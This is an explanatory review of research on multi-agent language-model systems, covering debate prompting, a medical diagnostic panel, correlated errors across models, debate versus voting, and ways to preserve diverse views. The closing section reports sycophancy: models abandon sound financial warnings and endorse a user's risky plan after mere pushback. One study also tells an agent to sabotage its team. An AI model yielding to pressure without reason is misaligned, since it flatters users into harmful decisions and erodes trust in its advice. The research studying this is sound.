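Oh and colleagues designed DReaMAD to counter the entrenchment they had observed in games of Nim. It has two stages before the debate. In the first, the model restates the rules and the current position in its own words, then writes a general strategy for winning. This is meant to make the model favor the right move from the start, so that any entrenchment reinforces that move. In the second, each agent writes its own instructions based on this analysis, so that the agents approach the position in different ways. They then debate for up to three rounds.

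Oh and colleagues measured the effect of the first stage separately by having single agents choose moves in four games. The agents used either the strategy prompts or one of two common alternatives. One alternative asks the model to think step by step, and the other, ReAct, has it alternate between reasoning and action. The table shows how often each model chose the best move, averaged over the four games.

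| Model | ReAct | Step by step | Strategy prompts, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 46% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 48% | 48% |

Strategy prompts beat ReAct by an average of 9.5 points and step-by-step prompts by 6.5. The 9.5-point gain is one of the paper's two headline results, and it involves no debate or diversity. The other is a win rate 19 points higher than ordinary debate's in full games against GPT-4o. The method behind that result combines better prompts with different instructions for each agent.

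The first stage seems to work by prompting models to remember a strategy, so it does little when there is none to remember. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in Nim rose from 75% with ReAct to 100%, and Nim has a simple winning strategy that a model may well have seen in training. The prompts did not help consistently in Chomp, a game in which players take blocks from a grid. The first player can always win Chomp, but nobody knows a general rule for how.

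To isolate the effect of diversity, the researchers ran the debate both with one shared set of strategy prompts and with different prompts for each agent. Agents with different prompts won more games across four versions of Nim, with 50 games in each setting. This is the best evidence that variety itself helps. However, when each agent writes its own instructions, there is also more than one chance to find a good strategy, so part of the gain may not come from the agents seeing the game differently. GPT-4o also chose better moves when a higher sampling temperature made the prompts more varied, but the researchers raised the temperature in both stages, which could have changed the quality of the strategies as well as their variety.

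DReaMAD's gains are smaller outside of games. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.9% with DReaMAD, 77.4% with ordinary debate and 76.9% with a vote, but GPT-4o scored slightly lower with DReaMAD (83.9%) than with ordinary debate (84.3%) or a vote (84.8%). On competition math problems, DReaMAD's results overlap with those of a vote.

Models trained to reason at length may also need less of this kind of help. Qwen3-4B can answer either directly or after a long chain of reasoning. In four versions of Nim, DReaMAD raised the direct mode's win rate by 45%, to 97.9% of the reasoning mode's win rate without debate.

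### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The best-known system with assigned roles is probably Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians who question one another's conclusions. The panel can ask about the patient, order tests or give a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which describes an earlier version, it also checks the cost and reviews its reasoning before it proceeds.

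In results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the panel correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that generalist physicians were right in 36% of cases with reference materials and 22% without. This comparison can't show whether the panel's roles help, because the underlying model might beat the physicians without them. It also puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they worked alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team.

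Comparing the panel with the same model working alone is more informative than comparing it with physicians. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt diagnosed 78.9% correctly. The panel added about four points, or roughly 13 of the 304 cases, so the model accounts for most of the lead over physicians. The panel also lowered the estimated cost per case by about $3,000 from $8,400. On a second set of 325 more typical cases from emergency departments, it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost.

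Weaker models gained more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% alone and nearly 69% with the panel. DReaMAD also helped GPT-4o-mini more than GPT-4o. In both cases, the system takes the model through steps that a stronger model may already take without prompting.

Even the four points can't be credited to the roles alone. The panel also follows a set procedure, checks costs and reviews its own reasoning, while the model without it received only a short prompt. A single agent instructed to follow the same steps might do just as well. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, but that study will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions, not with those of the same model without a panel.

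## Does it help to mix different models?

Mixing models can raise accuracy because different models have fewer mistakes in common than copies of one model. A vote among different but equally capable models can beat a vote among copies by a few points. But even the strongest models share many mistakes, and weak models can outvote a strong one. Debate among mixed models is usually no more accurate than a vote among the same models when both produce the same number of answers. There is little direct evidence on whether mixing models reduces social bias.

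### How many independent opinions a team has

Copies of one model sample their answers separately, but a question that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them, so they tend to be wrong together. The correlation of their errors, ρ, measures this tendency. When ρ is 0, knowing that one agent is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is, and when ρ is 1, the agents are always right or wrong together. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions. If ρ is 0, both are wrong on 9% of them. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on 19.5%, so when one agent is wrong, the other is also wrong 65% of the time.

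A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

The effective number of independent agents can be derived from the share of agents that are wrong on each question. If the agents are independent, the variance of this share is σ²/n, where n is the number of agents and σ² is the variance for one agent. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1), which makes it equal to the variance for n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent agents. Nine agents with ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds two.

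Nguyen and colleagues tested five small models and measured correlations between 0.34 and 0.80 among copies of the same model, before the copies had read one another's answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.35, so even a huge group of copies is equivalent to fewer than three independent agents. For Gemma-3-12B on competition math problems, the correlation was about 0.78, which lowers the limit to 1.3 agents.

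The formula measures independent information, not accuracy. An agent that answered by tossing a coin would make errors unrelated to anyone else's and would still be useless. Correlations between pairs also can't fully describe a larger group. Suppose three agents each get half of a set of two-option questions wrong, and no pair's errors are correlated. If all three are fully independent, their majority is right half the time. But the error rates and pairwise correlations would be the same if all three were wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one was wrong on each of the rest, equally often for each agent. The majority would then be right on 75% of the questions.

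### Different models share many mistakes

Answers from different models are less correlated than answers from copies of the same model, but they are far from independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions asking for rough estimates of quantities, the correlation was 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 among answers from one model and 0.42 among six models of similar accuracy, drawn from a pool of 15 that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

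With Chen's figures, nine copies of one model count as 1.2 independent agents, and nine different models count as 2.1. Nguyen and colleagues extended the formula to teams with several copies of each model. In a team with three copies of each of three models, each agent works with two copies of itself and six agents of other kinds. The denominator is then 1 + 2 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.42, and the nine agents count as 1.8.

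Choosing models from different developers doesn't always make their errors more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops. It reports a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and the 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found no such gap when leading models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different providers.

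Accurate models seem especially likely to get the same questions wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found this pattern among hundreds of older models, even when the models had different developers and designs. In their data on 71 models, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since accurate models will all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong.

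In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the least correlated pairs of models combined a leading model with a small open one (a correlation of 0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, and the accuracy of its vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%. On a second test set, where the leading models were hardly more accurate than the small ones, the large mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

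### When a mixed vote is more accurate

Chen's results also suggest that mixing works best when the models are about equally good. A vote among three answers from different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On competition math, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could be due to chance. When models differ in ability, two weak ones can outvote a strong one. Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, the vote scored on average 10 points lower than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points lower on an easier mix of questions.

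Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set, the majority was right on 77.7% and the best single judge on 84.2%. All nine agreed on 319 pairs in the first set and were wrong on 9% of those. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which human raters disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

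*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best of those models scored 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. However, the paper identifies the best model by its score on the same test questions, so someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still be safer with a vote.

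A vote also can't produce an answer that no model gave. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool missed the same 17 of 330 competition math problems, which limits any vote among them to about 95% accuracy. The limit doesn't strictly apply to debate, because agents can reach an answer that none of them had at the start, as some of Du and colleagues' agents did. Multiple-choice tests tend to hide such shared failures. On each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10 questions.

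### Does debate add anything to the mix?

Researchers began mixing models in debates soon after the first papers on the method. In *ReConcile* (2023), Chen, Saha and Bansal had different chatbots discuss questions and read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence. A vote weighted by confidence decided the final answer. The paper reported better results than earlier forms of debate. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, argued that debate among identical agents gets too much credit and that mixing models is the remedy.

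A mixed team could do well because its members debate or simply because it pools different models. Ferreira and colleagues separated these explanations by extending their nine-answer comparison to 80 teams of three different small models. Voting averaged 89.4% and debate among the same models averaged 88.4%, a gap of 1.04 points before rounding. A repeat with other questions found a gap of 0.93 points. Debate won in only 83 of 320 combinations of team and task, and in the median case the two methods tied.

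The gap was larger for less varied teams. Two copies of a stronger model and one weaker model scored 2.7 points lower by debating than by voting. Teams with four different models did about as well by debating as by voting. Debate clearly won in one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU, when the team had a second copy of its weakest model. With so many comparisons, one win could be luck.

Yet mixed teams were better at correcting themselves, overturning 63.7% of the wrong majorities among their first answers, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This is consistent with the result against voting, because the 63.7% doesn't account for the right majorities that debate overturns or the wrong ones that more independent answers would have corrected. Suppose a team's first majority is right on 85 of 100 questions. Debate corrects 9 of the 15 wrong majorities but overturns 5 right ones, so the team ends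 with 89 right. A vote that instead adds six more independent answers corrects only 7 but overturns only 2, and ends with 90.

Mixed teams may also make more mistakes that are easy to correct. If two weak models outvote a strong one that is right, the strong model can explain its answer to them. When copies of the same model share a mistake, often none of them has the right answer. But getting more answers from the strong model can also improve the vote, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that voting already captures the full benefit of mixing models.

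Some mixed teams of weak and middling models beat their best member's single answer by at least 10 points on knowledge questions. In those cases, the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting. However, both methods used nine answers, while the best member gave only one. Overall, a team's accuracy depended mostly on how good its members were, ranging from 75.6% for teams of weak models to 93.7% for teams of strong ones.

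### Expertise and compromise

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams whose members differed much more in ability, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Teams of four discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The tests used 100 questions per benchmark, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | Right agent picked each time |
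|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Discussion beat the vote on every benchmark, which suggests it can keep weak members from outvoting strong ones. The agents had several turns to speak, though, so the two methods didn't use equal amounts of compute. Ordinary teams also scored below their best model on all five benchmarks, by 10.5 points on MATH-500 and by 2 points or less on the others.

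Pappu and colleagues report that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when they knew who it was. The "best member" is whichever agent was right on a given question, so the comparison is with the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team score of 28.0 is 41.1% below the 47.5 in that column. No real team can expect to reach that standard, and the same is true of Bertalanič and Fortuna's oracle.

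In addition, the range covers only the teams that did not know who the expert was. Teams that knew fell short by 3.7% to 24.2% and beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers chose the expert separately for each question, based on which agents had done best on it, and a real system does not have that information.

Naming the expert helped much less in three exercises that psychologists use with human teams. Teams of agents built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mix of the two ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea, or ranked four candidates for student president. One agent in each team received the expert's information. A team's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and its correct position.

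On the Moon exercise, the team's error was 78.7% higher than the expert agent's when the other agents didn't know who the expert was, and 81.8% higher when they did. On the sea exercise, the gap rose from 55.6% to 58.6%. It narrowed only on the election exercise, from 98.7% to 73.5%. In earlier studies, human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest that compromise is the reason. On the Moon and election exercises, teams did worse the more often members proposed a position between the expert's and their own, and better the more often they deferred to the expert. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, as the expert says, and the three others put it 5th. Averaging the four gives 7th place, an error of six places. Teams may have made better use of a named expert on the benchmarks because multiple-choice answers can't be averaged this way.

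Compromise also protects a team from a bad member. If three honest agents correctly rank an item 5th and a saboteur ranks it 13th, the average is again 7th, but now the error is only 2. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. They suggest that compromise explains both this resistance to sabotage and the wasted expertise, although the sabotage tests used teams without an expert. Teams of identical models also wasted expertise, so mixing models isn't the cause of the habit.

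### Hiding the models' names

Agents in a mixed team might also react to which model wrote an answer. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tested this in TRUST, Dietrich's own system for rating political statements. A critical agent, a balanced agent and a charitable agent score each statement from −2 to 2 for its factual argument, its respect for others and its emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each agent reads the other two's scores and reasons and may revise its own. The mixed team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each of three uniform teams used one of these models for all three roles.

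After revising, the mixed team reached agreement in 61% of cases, compared with 45% for the Claude and GPT teams and 30% for the Gemini team. Dietrich regards the higher agreement as a sign of robustness, but conformity would also produce it, and these statements have no correct scores to check against. Agents on the mixed team moved 0.35 points toward their peers' average, compared with 0.22 on the Claude team, 0.41 on the Gemini team and 0.64 on the GPT team.

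Hiding the models' names when agents read one another's scores changed the agents' movement toward their peers by less than 0.02 points. When Dietrich also hid the name of the model that supplied the agents with checked facts, this movement fell by 0.03 to 0.09 points in the uniform teams and rose by 0.03 in the mixed one. None of these effects is statistically significant. Two sets of runs under the same conditions, with all names visible, differed by up to 0.06 points, so the contrast between mixed and uniform teams may well be due to chance.

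### Biases that all the models share

Okawa's small test with a mixed group suggested that mixing models can dilute a bias that only some of them have. But Kim and colleagues' work on hiring suggests that all the models may share a bias. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since one odd human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

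Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen applicants at random. The 20% shows how little protection an applicant gets from a variety of models, but it doesn't measure prejudice, because some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job.

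The best-supported way to improve accuracy with a mixed team is to have models of similar ability vote. Mixing reduces bias only if the models lean in different directions, so designers would first have to test each model alone. Such differences may be more valuable in policy deliberation, where the aim can be to keep several views, than on questions with one right answer.

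## What if the goal is to keep several views?

A group of agents that all give the same answer to a question of value or policy may have failed, because the user often needs to know where reasonable people would disagree and why. Designers can keep more views by using a different model for each value, limiting what agents read from one another, or training a single model to list several positions. However, small models often drop an assigned value or nationality during a discussion, and there is little evidence that these systems disagree in the ways people do.

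### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Agents solving a math problem should end up agreeing on the right answer, but a question such as how a city should respond to high rents has no single right answer. Suppose one agent speaks for tenants, one for builders and one for taxpayers, and all three choose public housing. A planner might conclude that the policy would hurt none of these groups, but the agents may have agreed only because they conformed to one another or because their underlying model is biased toward public housing. Sela (2026) calls such agreement artificial consensus in *Preserving Disagreement*.

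Theorists of democratic deliberation have also moved away from treating consensus as the goal. Earlier theorists wanted rational argument to lead to universal agreement, as Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) explain in *Plurals*. Later theorists gave more room to personal experience and storytelling, and accepted that people may still legitimately disagree after a perfect discussion. They consider a discussion successful if it clarifies what participants think and why.

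Consensus is also a poor guide to how well a debate went. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had agents built on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro discuss city planning and politics. Human raters read pairs of transcripts and picked the better discussion. Whether a debate had reached consensus predicted their choice only 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An average of four measures of the process predicted it 70% to 75% of the time. The measures were how far agents revised their positions for good reasons, whether they responded to one another, how evenly influence was spread, and whether agreement came gradually.

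Part of that advantage is built in, since the raters were told to look for nearly the same qualities. The measures also favor some convergence, because an agent counts as responsive only when it moves closer to the others' average position. Two agents that understood each other perfectly but kept their views would score zero on responsiveness. To judge whether a system keeps several views, researchers need to measure which views are in the final result.

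### Overton pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides a definition that such a measure could use. It classes an answer to a question as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Designers may add further limits, for example to exclude dangerous answers. The set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, a term borrowed from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole set.

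They contrast this with two other kinds of pluralism. A steerable model can take on a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Suppose 70% of a country supports a policy, 20% opposes it and 10% wants a compromise. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions every time. A steerable model argues for whichever one the user requests, and a distributional model gives the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time.

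Researchers could find the window of reasonable answers to a question by surveying people and grouping their answers. Suppose the survey finds five reasonable answers, and a response contains four positions, three of which are among the five. The response covers 60% of the window, and 75% of its positions are reasonable. Standard multi-agent debate tends to lower coverage because agents that began with different answers end with the same one.

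Copies of one model may also start with little variety. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and please users. For all the Llama and Gemma models they tested, this training made the distribution of answers to international survey questions less like that of people in the United States, Japan and Germany.

### A simulated focus group

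Plurals is a free software library for building discussions among simulated people. It can base their personas on the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens. The program picks a real respondent, weighting the choice to match the national population, and turns that person's demographics and political opinions into a prompt. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that agents with these personas nearly always gave more varied responses than agents told only that they were liberal or conservative, though they note that this is almost true by definition.

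The designer then chooses a structure, which determines which agents read each other's answers. In an ensemble, all agents answer separately. In a chain, each agent builds on earlier answers, and in a debate, two agents take turns. A graph lets the designer choose which answers reach which agents. For a company memo about a workplace incident, for instance, a woman's comments could go to the agents playing the human resources manager, the public relations officer and a new employee, which gives her more influence than a vote would. The designer also gives agents separate instructions for using what they read, such as to value personal stories or to criticize and revise. A moderator that took no part in the discussion can then summarize it.

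The researchers tested whether simulated groups could help write proposals that appeal to real people from the same group. Participants chose between a proposal written with Plurals and one the same model had written directly.

| Proposal | Model | Simulated group | Real participants | Chose the Plurals version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel company | GPT-4o | 10 conservatives | 20 conservatives, 15 choices each | 88% |
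| Charter school | Claude Sonnet | 3 liberal parents | 20 liberal parents, 15 choices each | 69% |
| Homeless shelter nearby | Claude Sonnet | 3 liberals | 20 liberals, 10 choices each | 66% |

In early trials for the solar panel test, when asked to appeal to conservatives, GPT-4o tended to write political clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. When simulated conservatives said what they personally wanted from a solar company, few of their requests were ideological. A moderator then turned the answers into one proposal. In the other two tests, the simulated group criticized a draft and another agent revised it.

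These results are stronger evidence for persuasion than for pluralism, because each simulated group came from one side of politics and produced a single proposal. The directly written versions also involved fewer steps, so a single agent might have done as well if it had been asked which practical features conservative customers want, or told to criticize and revise its own draft. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for finding what appeals to an audience can also be used for harmful persuasion.

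### The AI Council

Sela's AI Council is designed to preserve disagreement between values. Three "champions" each argue for a different policy over three rounds, in which they present it, criticize the alternatives and respond to criticism. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value, then read the whole debate and rank the policies without seeing one another's rankings. One evaluator favors bold risks, one practicality, one measurable performance and one simplicity, while the other three favor security.

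Sela ran 120 of these deliberations on two questions. The first was how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with protecting children, and the options were an intensive support program with small caseloads, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The second was how cities should make housing affordable, and the options were rent control, looser building rules, and public housing paid for by new taxes.

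For each question, Mistral-7B played every part in 25 runs. In another 35, the evaluators were Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Dolphin3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Gemma2-9B, and three of these models also played the champions. Sela measured agreement with an index that runs from 0% for an even split to 100% for a unanimous vote. If the most popular option gets m of the seven votes, the published values follow

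(m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

Three votes therefore give an index of 14.3%, four give 35.7% and five give 57.1%. The index is easy to mistake for a share of the votes, so the table also gives the corresponding average number of votes.

| Question | Models | Concentration index | Votes for the most popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | One | 70.9% | 5.6 of 7 |
| Child welfare | Seven | 46.1% | 4.5 of 7 |
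| Housing | One | 46.0% | 4.5 of 7 |
| Housing | Seven | 22.9% | 3.4 of 7 |

Mixing models reduced the leading option's support by about one vote on each question. It also changed the outcome on housing, where public housing had won 23 of 25 runs with one model. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, looser building rules won 3, and 5 were ties. On child welfare, the intensive program won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of 35 with seven.

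A low index doesn't prove that the agents represented different values. Seven evaluators choosing at random would average an index of about 29%, higher than the 22.9% for the mixed housing teams. The consistent choices of particular evaluators are better evidence. Those assigned risk and performance each chose looser building rules 74% of the time, and the one assigned practicality chose public housing 91% of the time.

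That last evaluator was Mistral-7B, the only model used in the comparison runs. In the mixed teams, it mostly chose public housing and the intensive program, which also won when it filled every role. Some of the agreement in the comparison runs may therefore reflect Mistral-7B's strong preferences. Another model filling every role might have produced less agreement, which Sela could have checked by running each of the seven models alone.

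Of the three evaluators assigned the value of security, Gemma2-9B kept choosing established methods in the child welfare runs, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted toward arguments about performance. Sela correctly counts this as evidence that mixing models creates diversity. But if two agents with the same value disagree because they use different models, a user can't safely assume that other disagreements in the group are conflicts between values.

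### Why the evaluators work alone

Sela kept the evaluators apart because earlier versions had failed. When evaluators read summaries of everyone else's criticisms, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticized, often one that none of them had chosen at first. When each evaluator saw criticism only from agents with opposing values, even one counterargument could still make it abandon its position. In a third version, evaluators reread their own reasoning to check whether it fit their value, but they changed no votes in ten runs.

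Sela concludes that models of this size either keep a position or give it up entirely, with no intermediate stage where they consider an argument and reject it. The final design is closer to an independent vote after a shared reading than to multi-agent debate.

The champions' debate may also push evaluators toward the same option. Sela suspects this happened on child welfare, because rewriting the three options to sound equally attractive left the index at 48.6%. But the intensive program offers families more help, and the evaluators may have preferred it for that reason. The evaluators never voted without first reading a debate, so the debate's effect on their votes is unknown.

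### Checking whether an agent argues from its value

In the second intervention, Claude Sonnet 4 rated from 0 to 1 how faithfully each evaluator had reasoned from its assigned value. It received the value, its definition and the evaluator's reasoning, but not the vote or the debate. An evaluator's first choice normally earns two points and its second choice one. Sela multiplied these points by the rating, so a first choice counted for 1.9 points if the evaluator's reasoning was rated 0.95, and 1.22 if it was rated 0.61.

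This coherence check lowered the concentration index from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare but raised it from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing. No evaluator changed its vote, so both changes come from giving some votes less weight. The evaluators' average ratings on housing explain the increase.

| Value | Model | Most common housing choice | How often | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Looser building rules | 74% | 0.95 |
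| Risk | Mistral-NeMo | Looser building rules | 74% | 0.86 |
| Security | Three models | Rent control | 67% | 0.72 |
| Practicality | Mistral-7B | Public housing | 91% | 0.63 |
| Simplicity | Dolphin3-8B | Rent control | 49% | 0.61 |

The two evaluators with the highest ratings favored the same policy, so giving their votes more weight made the result less varied. But on child welfare, evaluators with low ratings mostly agreed with the majority, so giving them less weight helped the minority. A system that rewards good reasoning will reduce diversity whenever its best reasoners agree.

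The ratings may also depend on more than faithfulness. Sela notes that an evaluator assigned security can easily use words such as "stability" when supporting a proven program, but that defending deregulation in the same terms is harder. GPT-5.2 gave similar ratings, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.88 on the two questions, but the same words could have influenced it.

In 19 of the 35 runs, the weighting changed which housing policy had the most points. Sela recommends reporting results with and without the weighting. Sela also used the ratings to examine pairs of values that should conflict, such as security and risk. In about a third of cases on each question, the two sides disagreed and both had reasoned faithfully.

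### Cultural norms

Researchers have also used debate to make answers fit different cultures. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), Ki, Rudinger and colleagues used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The agents classified a character's behavior as following the local norm, breaking it or doing neither. Two different models answered, commented on each other's answers and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

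The table gives averages over seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters or, for debate, over all 21 pairs of those models. The last column is the average ratio of accuracy on each cultural region to accuracy on English-speaking countries, so 1 would mean equal accuracy on average.

| Setup | Accuracy | Relative accuracy across regions |
|---|---|---|
| One small model | 48.6% | 0.905 |
| One small model, told the local norm | 66.9% | 0.960 |
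| Same, after reflecting on its answer | 68.9% | 0.969 |
| Debate, both models told the norm | 76.3% | 0.972 |
| Gemma 2 27B alone, told the norm | 79.2% | 0.964 |

Debate clearly made the small models more accurate, and the debaters' own answers improved before the judge gave its verdict. But the judge was more accurate answering alone than the average debate it judged. Telling a model the norm reduced the gap between regions far more than debate did. Ki and colleagues didn't compare debate with a vote.

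The task also uses an answer key with one norm per story, so it can test whether an answer fits a country's customs, but not whether a system preserves disagreement among people in that country.

### National personas that give way

Cultural personas have proved unstable on questions without an answer key. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) put GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with different nationalities into groups of five to discuss international relations. Each agent answered a survey question privately before and after the discussion. The researchers left out agents whose first answers didn't fit the survey results for their country.

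Agents that started out alone in their opinion against four others changed it 53% of the time. When all five started with different opinions, 81% changed. Peer influence can't explain all of this, because agents also changed their answers 29% of the time when all five agreed from the start. In a debate, almost 16% of the final private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion.

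The first speaker had an unusually large influence on the group's decision. Yet first speakers often changed their opinion before anyone else spoke, apparently because the prompt listed the other participants' nationalities. Some agents also switched nationality.

When agents were told to debate and stand by their beliefs, first speakers changed their opinions less often and had less influence on the group than when agents were told to collaborate. But agents claimed the wrong nationality in 3.1% of messages, compared with 0.3% in collaboration, and new, unexplained opinions were also more common. The results come from one old model, and newer ones may hold a persona better. Still, they give designers a reason to compare agents' private answers before and after a discussion, rather than assume that assigning five nationalities will produce five perspectives.

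### Training one model to give several views

If agents keep giving way to one another, one alternative is to use a single model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained single models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarize them. During training, a program compared the model's list with a set of reference perspectives and rewarded it for covering more of them. The program could match each reference perspective only once, so the model couldn't earn credit twice for the same view in different words. A second reward, with a fifth of the weight, went to lists without repetition. Without this second reward, the model's responses kept getting longer as training went on.

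The table compares four systems. The first score measures how well a response covers the reference perspectives in Fu and colleagues' own test, and the second comes from a separate benchmark of social and political questions.

| System | Own test (0–100) | Separate benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
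| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Several community models plus a summarizer | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training improved Qwen3-8B's results on both tests, and the trained model beat the system with several models on both. GPT-5.4 did far worse than the trained model on Fu and colleagues' test but slightly better on the separate benchmark. The separate benchmark is the fairer comparison because the model was trained on perspectives from the same dataset as Fu and colleagues' test.

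Another weakness is that a language model wrote the reference perspectives and people reviewed them afterward. Fu and colleagues warn that these perspectives may favor majority values. A model can learn to reproduce them without representing the views they leave out. The comparison also doesn't show whether debate can add views, because the community models never debated and only wrote separate responses for another model to combine.

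### Keeping a view under pressure

A model that can list many views may still abandon them when a user objects. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka therefore argued that pluralism has to be visible within each conversation. If a model agrees with every user, its answers will look diverse across users, but each person will hear only their own opinion. They want a model to say when its view is one of several, to point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and to change its position only for a reason.

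In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model explains the risk. The user replies that it is being too cautious, without giving a new argument, and the model endorses the plan. The researchers tested 198 conversations of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Claude moved toward the user's view in 73% of its conversations and GPT-4o in 81%. Human coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's had a good reason.

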